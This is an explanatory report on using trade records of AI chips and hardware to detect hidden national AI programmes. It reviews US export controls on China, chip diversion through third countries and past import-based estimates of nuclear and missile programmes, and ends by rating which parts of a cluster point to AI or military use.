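# Trade flows of AI chips and computing hardware as evidence of hidden AI programmes

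## What a shipment of chips can reveal about a hidden AI programme

Governments and private analysts use trade records to estimate how much AI computing power a country has acquired and who controls it. That power comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. A large AI system needs thousands of these chips, and most countries must import either the chips or the parts and machines to make them. Analysts use customs declarations, shipping documents, licences, invoices and serial numbers from these imports to try to work out how many chips a country holds, how many arrived by concealed routes, and whether any serve a military or secret programme. Trade records give the most direct evidence about how many chips a country holds and the least direct evidence about whether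 they serve such a programme. Most of the evidence concerns China, whose access to advanced chips the United States has restricted since 2022.

### Why AI hardware leaves a trail

A trained AI model is a file that can cross borders without passing through customs, but the machines that train it are shipped as freight and come from a short list of companies. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design the accelerators that matter most here. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia's Asian suppliers include the foundry TSMC in Taiwan and the memory maker SK Hynix in South Korea (Fortune, 2025). An accelerator needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to work at full speed. Another kind of company packages and tests the finished parts. The foundries depend on imported tools, notably from ASML in the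 Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Server makers such as Super Micro Computer of California mount the accelerators in AI servers, typically eight to a machine, and data centre operators join many servers into a cluster over a fast network. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* cites a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and does not fit in a backpack. It notes that smuggled servers instead travel through third countries and intermediary companies. A rack-scale system of that family holds 72 accelerators, so 7,200 of them would fill a hundred racks and weigh about 180 metric tons. Shipments of that size leave documents, though these may be false.

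Because accelerators differ in performance, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. They multiply the count of each model by its performance relative to an H100 and add up the results. This is convenient, but a figure based on arithmetic performance alone leaves out memory capacity and how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, counts as about one H100e on peak arithmetic although it has more memory. When the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, its criteria were these data-exchange speeds, according to Nvidia (2025).

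AI accelerators are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Transshipment means routing goods through a third country on the way to their destination, and is routine and legal in itself. Diversion means moving goods, without the required permission, to a buyer or destination other than the declared one. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes the usual pattern, in which chips are sold lawfully abroad and later diverted to China.

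Southeast Asia shows how hard it can be to tell lawful trade from diversion, because import totals look the same in both cases. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced US chips, out of proportion to their economies. It attributes this mostly to data centres there lawfully renting computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips, but says some of the chips probably went on to China.

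The end user is the organisation that finally operates the hardware, which may not be its buyer, importer or owner on paper. Renting complicates this because one company runs the machines while its customer decides what they compute. The chip never moves, as Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) puts it, but a customer in a restricted country can still use it.

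### Three things that "covert" can mean

"Illegal", "military" and "secret" are separate claims about a chip shipment, and each can be true when the other two are false. People discussing smuggled chips easily go from the first claim to the other two.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China in breach of export controls. Much of it was servers containing Nvidia chips. Reuters's summary of the allegations covers where the servers went but mentions neither a military customer nor a hidden AI project. A company that wanted better chips for an ordinary chatbot would also have had a motive to buy them.

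A military can use AI chips without anyone breaching export rules. The US armed forces, for example, can openly buy Nvidia hardware at home without an export licence. Sales to China are a more relevant but weaker example. In November 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Tencent has called its listing a mistake. Some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after their licences had cleared, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for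 China* (2026). The data are good evidence of lawful sales to firms with alleged military links, but no evidence of military use, because a listing is a judgement about a company and doesn't show what any particular chip computes.

The third claim is that a state or company is running a covert programme, meaning AI development whose existence, scale or military purpose it conceals from other states. The example here is partly hypothetical, because a programme that stays hidden does not become a public case. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20 chips to China in 2024, when the sales were legal, Fortune reported. Suppose a Chinese company used some of them to train a large civilian model and concealed the work from foreign governments. The company would have broken no export rule, and the work would have had no military purpose. The trade figures would have accurately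 included the chips but shown no sign of the project.

Smuggling is weak evidence of a secret programme. US rules restrict sales to companies headquartered in China whatever they intend to do with the chips, so a video platform and a weapons laboratory have much the same reason to hide a purchase. Concealment would be strong evidence only if ordinary buyers seldom needed it, which depends on what the rules forbade at the time.

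### What US controls covered, and when

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, which began on 7 October 2022. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy or manufacture "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Chip designers responded with products that fell just under the performance limits, and these went to China legally.

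The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap on 17 October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which captured more chips, extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East, and covered overseas companies with headquarters in China. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the limits then in force. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send H20s to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. An unlicensed shipment that was legal on 8 April would therefore have been a violation on 10 April. According to Nvidia, the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

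The Trump administration then loosened US policy. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January. In December 2025 President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. From December 2025 through May 2026 BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested.

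The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, under separate terms. The rule covers rented computing power too. An exporter needs a licence for any data centre in the world that it knows will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this amount equals about 750 H100s.

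BIS maintains that part of this was already the law. The 2023 rules covered exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and Holland & Knight explain that BIS now reads the phrase to include a data centre abroad whose main remote user is Chinese. But earlier BIS guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), had put the service of providing computing capacity outside the export regulations. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The number of chips counted as acquired in breach between 2023 and 2026 could therefore change a great deal depending on which reading the analyst chooses.

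The rule appears to stand unchanged as of early December 2026. It is an interim final rule, already in force but open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so amendments are possible. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from its effective date to obtain a licence. Congress may go further in the annual defence act, which had not yet passed in early December. Leaders of both chambers had reportedly agreed to attach three chip bills to it (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). One would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months. Another would require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

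Each of these dates marks a break in the trade data series. A fall in recorded exports to China after April 2025 could mean that fewer chips reached China, that the same demand moved to rented machines in Malaysia, or that chips were smuggled. After November 2026, some buyers in Southeast Asia had a reason to hide their activity for the first time.

### From a sale to a purpose

To infer a hidden AI programme from a shipment of chips, an analyst has to establish that the chips left a seller, reached a country and were installed, and that a particular organisation runs them for a particular purpose. Different records are relevant to each of these five claims.

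| Link | Records that bear on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Left a seller | Export licences, contracts, invoices, company accounts | An approved or agreed sale never ships |
| Reached a country | Customs statistics, shipping records, location software | The recorded country is only a stop on the way |
| Installed | Data-centre disclosures, power use, satellite images, inspections | The chips sit in a warehouse or move on |
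| Run by a certain operator | Customer checks, ownership registers, rental contracts | A tenant or parent company stands behind the named operator |
| Serve a certain purpose | Military tenders, research papers, workload logs, intelligence | The same machines do civilian and military work |

The H200 licences show how large an error can arise at the first link. The figure of 879,868 chips counts approvals, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the released records are marked "Approved, not shipped". In May 2026 about ten companies had clearance and none had received a chip. In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says that it has since stopped them. If Kessler and Nvidia are right, an analyst who added the approvals to China's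 stock would have overstated it by several hundred thousand chips. Company accounts can also mislead. Nvidia reported in early 2025 that 13 per cent of its revenue came from customers with a billing location in China, but an invoice can go to one country while the servers go to another.

The second and third links are difficult because chips can keep moving. US authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted chips to China. For most of that time, Singapore companies could buy advanced chips without a licence, so buying and importing them there does not prove wrongdoing. The dispute is over where the hardware went afterwards. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which blocks further shipments but is not a court finding about earlier ones. Records may improve, as Malaysia's trade minister has said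 data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. At the end of November, Nvidia also announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where its processors are.

Customs offices record the importer, which may be neither the data centre's operator nor its tenant, so evidence for the fourth link has to come from the data centre's own files. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the November rule, BIS expects exporters to obtain records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether its customers have Chinese owners. Those records go to exporters and regulators, so outside analysts will mostly not see them. The fifth link is even harder to establish, because the purpose of a dual-use chip depends on the software and data loaded onto it after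 delivery.

If an analyst is 80 per cent sure of each of the five links in the chain, given the ones before it, confidence in the whole argument is about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). Perfect customs and sales records would make the first two links certain and raise that figure only to 51 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that better trade data has limited value without other evidence of who runs the machines and why. Sometimes analysts find that evidence first. For example, a military tender may name a chip and its intended use, and the analyst can then check trade records to see whether the chips arrived.

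## How imports revealed, and misrepresented, earlier weapons programmes

Weapons inspectors estimated hidden programmes from imports long before anyone tried to count AI chips. A state that builds weapons in secret usually has to buy some materials or equipment abroad, and if one of these is scarce enough, the amount bought limits how much it can build. Analysts have used this reasoning on uranium enrichment in North Korea and Iran with moderate success. US intelligence agencies misapplied it to Iraq in 2002, and their conclusion became part of the case for war. Since 2022 analysts have tried it on Russian missiles, using chips as the import to count.

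### What states report to nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its older inspections concentrated on declared facilities. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, added reports on trade. Under Article 2.a.(ix), a state that accepts the protocol tells the agency about each export of the equipment and non-nuclear materials listed in Annex II, including the item, quantity, date, and intended place of use in the receiving country. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm the details, and that state has 60 days to answer.

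Annex I covers activities inside a country. Each year, states declare the scale of operations at each site that carries out a listed activity (Goodman and Stern, 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). The agency uses both sets of reports to judge whether a state's nuclear declarations are consistent and complete. If the agency finds a mismatch, the protocol obliges it to hear the state's explanation before drawing any conclusion.

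*Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009) points out that a state running a secret programme will not reveal it in these declarations, and that even an honest government may not know what passes through its free-trade zones. Tarvainen headed the unit that the IAEA set up in November 2004 to analyse nuclear trade, a year after Libya's secret weapons programme came to light and exposed a procurement network spanning many countries.

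In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments to report exports they had refused and purchase enquiries their companies had received but not filled, neither of which the protocol requires. Customs statistics record only goods that moved, whereas a refused enquiry shows what someone wanted to buy and sometimes which machine it was for. By the end of 2007 the agency had approached some 20 states, and several were contributing. Participation is voluntary, and an earlier proposal to request such information from every member state had failed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, circulated notices of refused exports among its members, but in 2009 the agency did not regularly receive them.

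Buyers' enquiries come with their original details, but the buyer may not have stated the intended use adequately, according to *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014). Analysts compare the enquiries with business directories and with public trade statistics, which they search by HS code, the internationally agreed number under which customs offices classify a good. Many codes cover both nuclear and ordinary goods, so the *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* ranks codes by how likely the trade under them is to be relevant to nuclear work.

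*A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, by Mead, describes how the analyst checks quantities, dates, names and addresses in a state's declarations against trade records and looks for outliers. The analyst regularly monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts, but checks carbon fibre, lasers and pressure transducers, which have many innocent buyers, only when a case calls for it. If an outlier remains unexplained, the agency questions the state or sends inspectors. *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues, 2021) explains that the results also affect how long the agency thinks a state would need to complete each step towards weapons material, and therefore how often it inspects. The IAEA mostly uses trade analysis to decide where inspectors look, and relies on the inspectors to settle the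 question.

### From steel and bearings to centrifuges

North Korea admits no inspectors to most of its nuclear sites, so analysts have had to rely much more on its purchases as evidence. In November 2010 it showed visitors from Stanford University a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Analysts measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and North Korea claimed 8,000 a year for the hall. The visitors, including the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, wanted to know whether the country had more centrifuges elsewhere.

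*A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment* (Bistline, Blum, Hecker and colleagues, 2015) is the best documented estimate of this kind. It started with 30 components, materials and machines that a centrifuge programme needs. Experts removed those that North Korea could probably get without limit, such as uranium. That left seven possible bottlenecks, including high-strength aluminium, pivot bearings and maraging steel, a very strong iron alloy that few countries can make in its best grade.

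The researchers then asked two experts how much of each input North Korea had obtained from each possible supplier. For the best grade of maraging steel from Russia, their 10th percentile estimate was 25 tonnes and their 90th was 125 tonnes. A P-2 centrifuge, a Pakistani design, needs about 6 kg of finished maraging steel. That one supplier could therefore have provided enough for about 4,200 to 20,800 centrifuges, before any losses in working the metal.

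A computer drew random stocks from these ranges 10,000 times. For each draw it chose the numbers of older P-1 machines (x₁) and more powerful P-2 machines (x₂) that would give the most enrichment:

maximise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, subject to pᵢ₁x₁ + pᵢ₂x₂ ≤ sᵢ for every input i

Here c is the yearly output of one machine of each type, pᵢ is the amount of input i that one machine needs, and sᵢ is the stock of that input. The input that runs out first sets the limit. Pivot bearings ran out first in 36 per cent of the draws, more often than any other input.

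The median result was 35,400 SWU a year, more than four times the output North Korea had claimed, and in the model the chance that capacity exceeded the claim was 81 per cent. Bistline and colleagues call these numbers illustrative, and they do depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model originally treated each supplier's decision to sell as independent. When the researchers allowed for the chance that one country's sales made another's more likely, the median rose to 52,200. When they removed the limits on materials, it passed 170,000. The model's chance of almost no capacity was 14 per cent, while Hecker, who had visited the hall, put the chance that it was a mock-up below 5 per cent. The result is decent evidence that North Korea had more centrifuges than it had shown, but not a reliable estimate of the number.

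Pictures of the centrifuges have since improved the estimates. North Korean state media published pictures of two enrichment halls in September 2024 and January 2025, which showed centrifuges packed more densely than analysts had assumed. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* used the pictures to revise an earlier estimate, and concluded that the country could have produced a maximum of 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2025.

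Inspectors in Iraq had a rare chance to check a purchase against the material. Iraq had bought 100 tonnes of maraging steel for its centrifuge programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and later told inspectors that its military had melted the steel into ingots. The IAEA (1992) reported that in February 1992 a team sorted the ingots by size, weighed a sample from each group and estimated the total at 95.6 tonnes, give or take 10 per cent. The team considered this a reasonable match with Iraq's declaration. But the margin of error was almost 10 tonnes, enough for about 1,600 P-2 centrifuges at 6 kg each, so weighing alone could not have ruled out a hidden reserve of that size. The team also took samples for laboratory tests to determine whether the metal was still usable as maraging steel and who had produced it.

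Iran shows how a limit of this kind can expire. In *Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*, Albright and Walrond (2011) noticed that a new Iranian centrifuge design used carbon fibre for a flexible joint that is normally made from maraging steel. Carbon fibre is harder to use there, so they inferred that Iran was short of the steel. Sanctions had also made good carbon fibre difficult to buy. They thought Iran might have enough for a few thousand advanced centrifuges at most, and expected it to install up to a thousand starting in 2012.

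By February 2025 Iran had installed nearly 13,355, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). This doesn't prove the 2011 estimate wrong, since Iran had more than 13 years to buy or make more material. Burkhard and Albright, in *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, found later signs that Iran was returning to metal joints, probably of maraging steel. A limit estimated from imports holds only until the state buys more of the input, learns to make it, or learns to do without it.

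### When tubes stood in for a whole plant

In 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge plant that could eventually make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year. The main evidence was North Korea's effort to buy thousands of aluminium tubes from Germany and Russia, according to Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*. The tubes matched the outer casing of a P-2 centrifuge, but they were easy to buy. Albright suggested that North Korea might instead have put them in storage, bought them for another country, or planned a plant and never finished it.

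The number of centrifuges that a given amount of metal can make depends heavily on which part the metal is for. AFP (2005), citing a Japanese newspaper, reported that North Korea had obtained 150 tons of aluminium pipe, enough for 2,600 centrifuges. That is about 58 kg each, a plausible weight for heavy casings. A P-1 rotor, the part that spins, needs only 0.9 kg of high-strength aluminium in Bistline and colleagues' model. An analyst who mistook the casing metal for rotor metal would have estimated that the pipe was enough for more than 160,000 centrifuges.

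Albright thought that a country planning thousands of centrifuges should also have been buying the more sensitive parts in bulk, and that nobody had found such purchases. He concluded that a large plant probably did not exist. Less than four years later, North Korea displayed its 2,000 centrifuges. A hall seen in 2010 is weak evidence for the CIA's claim that a plant was under construction in 2002. Heinonen (2020), in *DPRK Uranium Enrichment History Annex*, used the dates of known acquisitions to put even a demonstration plant no earlier than 2005. But the episode also counts against Albright's inference, because a lack of detected purchases is good evidence only if analysts would have detected most of the purchases that were made.

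### Iraq's aluminium tubes

US agencies made a far more consequential mistake over Iraq. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy, each 900 mm long with an outer diameter of 81 mm and a wall 3.3 mm thick. United Nations restrictions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so secrecy about the purchase was weak evidence of what they were for.

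CIA analysts believed that the tubes were centrifuge rotors. The alloy was strong enough, and the diameter was close to that of a 1950s centrifuge. They gave most weight to the specification, which seemed too demanding for a rocket that would destroy itself on use. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had expertise in conventional weapons, supported them, judging the tubes a poor fit for rockets. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, judged that a few tens of thousands of centrifuges using tubes of this size could enrich enough uranium for a couple of weapons a year.

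Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, disagreed. The tubes' walls were roughly three times as thick as those of the early centrifuge, so Iraqi engineers would have had to machine each tube down. Iraq also had an 81 mm artillery rocket, copied from the Italian Medusa, and had made its casing from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in the 1980s. The specialists found it decisive that every measurement fitted the rocket without alteration, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were intended for anything other than rockets.

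In July 2004 the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets. It also noted that a US rocket used the same alloy, which undercut the claim that nobody would use such an expensive material for rockets. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached the same conclusion. It criticised the Army centre in particular for failing to find out what Iraq's own rockets were made of, a basic question in its field.

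The centrifuge analysts had asked whether the tubes could be made into rotors, and they could, with effort. A more useful question, which required looking up the rocket, was how much likelier the order would be if Iraq wanted centrifuges than if it wanted rockets. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred centrifuge programmes would order tubes with exactly these dimensions, and that half of all programmes to build this rocket would. The order would then be fifty times as likely if Iraq wanted rockets. An analyst who had started out thinking centrifuges five times as likely as rockets should have finished thinking rockets ten times as likely as centrifuges.

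### Russian missiles and the Common High Priority List

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, analysts got better physical evidence by taking apart the weapons Russia fired. In August 2022 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian military systems. Most came from US companies. The findings showed that Russian missiles depended on imported electronics, and analysts learned which ones to look for in trade statistics.

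The US Bureau of Industry and Security worked with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan to turn this kind of evidence into the Common High Priority List. The February 2024 version has 50 six-digit HS codes in four tiers. The first tier has four codes for integrated circuits, including processors and memory chips, and the second has five for items such as radio equipment and capacitors. The third and fourth tiers cover other electronics, bearings, optical parts and machines that make or test components. Exporters use the list to screen customers, and analysts use it to follow trade through countries that do not apply the sanctions.

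In April 2023 *The New York Times* described a Bureau document showing that Armenia's imports of chips and processors from the United States had risen by 515 per cent between 2021 and 2022, and that Armenia had sent 97 per cent of those products on to Russia. Other goods travelled through mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A sudden, large rise in a small economy's imports, nearly all of which it then exports, is good evidence of transshipment, but it doesn't identify the factory that received the chips or the missiles they were used in.

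The import totals were much less useful for estimating weapons output. In January 2024, the Kyiv School of Economics Institute and an international working group on sanctions estimated that Russia had imported about $8.8 billion of goods on the list in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Yet Russia made 420 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2023, up from 56 in 2021, according to an estimate reported by the *Financial Times* in July 2024.

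The two figures are compatible because each missile needs few chips. If a Kh-101 used 100 imported chips (a round number chosen for illustration), 420 missiles would need 42,000, far fewer than a country imports for cars, telephones and factory equipment. Russia could lose most of its imports and still have enough for missiles if the military had priority. The trade data support the narrower conclusion that Russia kept its access to Western electronics through third countries. They don't show how many missiles it built, which analysts can better estimate from serial numbers in wreckage or evidence from the factories.

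### Which steps carry over to AI chips

The procedure behind these estimates has four steps. An analyst finds an input that the programme cannot do without, estimates how much one weapon or machine needs, subtracts what civilian users consume, and divides what is left by the requirement per unit:

maximum output = (opening stock + imports + domestic production − civilian use) ÷ amount needed per unit

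When several inputs are scarce, the smallest result is the upper bound. If a state opens its stores, inspectors can also compare the calculated stock with a physical count, a method called material balance accounting.

The scarce input is easier to identify for AI than it was for centrifuges. The accelerator is the obvious candidate, and a large system uses so many that analysts do not have to search a national total for a handful of chips, as they did with the Kh-101 missile. For accelerators that China makes itself, analysts count imports of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. Substitution is still possible, as it was in Iran, because a state can use a larger number of older chips.

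A simple nuclear weapon needs a roughly known amount of enriched uranium, so analysts can use enrichment capacity, measured in separative work units (SWU), to estimate how many bombs a programme could make. No comparable amount of computing power turns a civilian AI project into a military one, and a smaller cluster can do the same training run if its operator is willing to wait.

Civilian demand is the main difficulty in using chip imports to detect a secret AI programme. Few North Korean factories had a civilian use for tonnes of the best maraging steel, so analysts could attribute most of it to centrifuges or weapons. AI chips, however, are mass-produced for a large civilian market. Suppose a country holds one million H100-equivalents and its known companies use 950,000, with each figure uncertain by 10 per cent. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. If the two errors are independent, the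 uncertainty in that remainder is about 138,000 (the square root of 100,000² + 95,000²), almost three times the remainder itself. An analyst could not reliably tell from these figures whether the country had a secret programme using 50,000 H100-equivalents or no secret programme.

A good upper bound on a country's chips can still refute a claim about an impossibly large hidden cluster, because a programme that runs entirely at home cannot use more chips than the country holds. The calculation must also include chips rented abroad. Refused orders can also be evidence of a hidden AI programme, but they are weaker evidence than in nuclear trade because the US controls also block orders from ordinary Chinese companies.

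Analysts could at least use wall thickness to settle whether Iraq's tubes were meant for rockets or centrifuges, because the two need different thicknesses. An AI server has no comparable feature that would show whether its buyer is military or civilian.

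## Which parts of an AI cluster are telling and which are ambiguous

An AI server needs switches, cables, cooling and power equipment around it, and an analyst may find any of these in a trade record. The analyst needs to know whether the buyer is building a large AI cluster or doing ordinary computing, such as running websites and company databases, and, separately, whether the buyer is military or civilian. Accelerators and fast network switches are strong evidence of a large cluster. Hardly any part is useful evidence of a military buyer, because weapons laboratories, weather services and chatbot companies use much the same equipment. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, a part is good evidence only if one kind of buyer orders it much more often than the other.

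### Signs of a large cluster

Accelerators are the most telling part of an AI cluster, partly because of their price. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. Someone who buys thousands of chips at that price is unlikely to be using them to host websites.

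The main alternative use for AI chips is scientific simulation. The Swiss weather service, for example, runs a physics-based forecasting model on the same type of chip. Lapillonne, Hupp and colleagues (2026), in *Operational numerical weather prediction with ICON on GPUs (version 2024.10)*, report that the model runs 5.6 times faster on these chips than on ordinary processors. But science accounts for few of the world's accelerators. JUPITER, a very large European research computer, has about 6,000 nodes with four accelerators each, or about 24,000 in total, according to ECMWF's *Reaching JUPITER*. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Even a hundred machines the size of JUPITER would hold only about 12 per cent of them, so an unexplained order for thousands of accelerators is probably for AI.

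A complete AI server is slightly better evidence than loose accelerators, which might be spares or end up in desktop machines. But the buyer could still be using it for simulation rather than AI, and Nvidia markets its B200 server for both.

Gaming cards are much weaker evidence. A card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 can do the calculations AI needs, but it lacks the direct chip-to-chip links found in Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, and ordinary customers buy it in huge numbers. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a report by the Washington research group C4ADS, describes a Chinese university's tender for ten RTX 4090s and two data-centre chips to control a container terminal remotely. Ten cards are far too few for a large cluster, but a bulk order that included server cases would be more suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, so the kind of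 tracking they assess could miss a programme that relied on such cards.

Fast network switches are strong evidence when they accompany accelerators. Many clusters use InfiniBand, a type of network designed for supercomputers, and each port on Nvidia's QM9700 switch carries 400 gigabits a second. Few offices need nearly that much, but simulation does. Cisco describes the network between accelerators as serving them "while solving a scientific problem or executing AI training". Cables alone are weak evidence because many kinds of data centre use them.

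A large shipment of the fastest optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, still suggests AI, but so many companies now buy them that it no longer stands out. The market researcher TrendForce estimated that transceivers running at 800 gigabits a second or faster would rise from 19.5 per cent of world shipments in 2024 to over 60 per cent by 2026, according to the trade site LEDinside. AI data centres are driving much of this growth. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) put sales of transceivers for AI at $16.5 billion in 2025.

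Liquid cooling suggests densely packed processors, but supercomputers built for simulation also need these. A lack of liquid cooling is little evidence against an AI cluster, since Nvidia sells air-cooled B200 servers for large clusters. Power equipment is the weakest evidence, because a factory or hospital may order the same transformers and generators.

Power use is far more informative once the machines are running. Training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, and the power draw rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe clamped around an accelerator's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. The pattern is harder to detect at a building's meter. An operator can also disguise it, although in small-scale tests the most effective disguise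 required 93 to 267 per cent more computing. Even a perfect reading would show only that the machines were training a model, not who the training was for.

### Why a military buyer rarely stands out

The design of an AI chip does not show whether it will be used for civilian or military work. A chip does the same job for a chatbot, a drug-design model, a facial-recognition system and a targeting model, which is to multiply large tables of numbers. Only the data and the trained model differ. Weapons simulation and conventional weather forecasting use other software, but they also repeat simple arithmetic over millions of points, so they can run on the same accelerators. Both usually need more precise numbers than AI does, so an accelerator with little capacity for high-precision arithmetic would suit them badly. An analyst could use that difference to distinguish simulation from AI, but not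 to distinguish weapons simulation from weather forecasting.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two supercomputers, Mission for classified national-security work only and Vision for unclassified work, including biomedical research. The same company will build both with the same Nvidia chips, network and liquid cooling, and the laboratory expects their AI capabilities to be similar. One weapons laboratory chose both machines together, so they are probably more alike than military and civilian clusters usually are.

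The same chip can appear in both military and civilian machines. The Military Applications Division of CEA, France's atomic energy commission, runs simulations to design and guarantee nuclear weapons without testing them. Its EXA1-HE computer has 477 nodes built around Nvidia's GH200, according to insideHPC (2024). JUPITER, which Europe's weather centre uses to train a forecasting system, has the same chip, and researchers trained part of a Swiss forecasting model on 64 GH200s, according to *Varda-single-1.0* (2026). An earlier section of the French machine has 12,960 ordinary AMD processors and no accelerators, according to CEA's *EXA*, so an analyst who followed only accelerators would have missed it.

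Civilian and military software are no easier to tell apart. Takshashila Institution (2026) cites a Reuters review of patents, tenders and research papers that found military applications of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model available to the general public. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also raises concerns about the use of commercial models for surveillance and targeting. The cluster that trained such a model may have had only civilian users, and the armed forces could run the finished model elsewhere on far fewer chips. In that case, even a complete record of the training cluster's parts would show no sign of military use.

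The ratings below are judgements about each part when an analyst has no other information about the buyer.

| Part | Evidence of a large AI cluster | Evidence of a military user | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, in thousands | Strong | Very weak | High price and few other uses, but insideHPC and ECMWF describe the same chip in weapons and weather work |
| Complete AI servers | Strong | Very weak | Nvidia sells them for AI and science |
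| Gaming cards | Weak, or moderate in bulk with server cases | Very weak | Reasoning from the large consumer market |
| Fast network switches | Strong with accelerators, moderate alone | Very weak | Cisco on AI and science; C4ADS found a QM9700 in a hospital project |
| Cables | Weak | None | Reasoning: many kinds of data centre use them |
| Fastest optical transceivers | Moderate | None | TrendForce on AI demand |
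| Liquid cooling | Moderate | Very weak | Los Alamos National Laboratory chose it for classified and unclassified machines |
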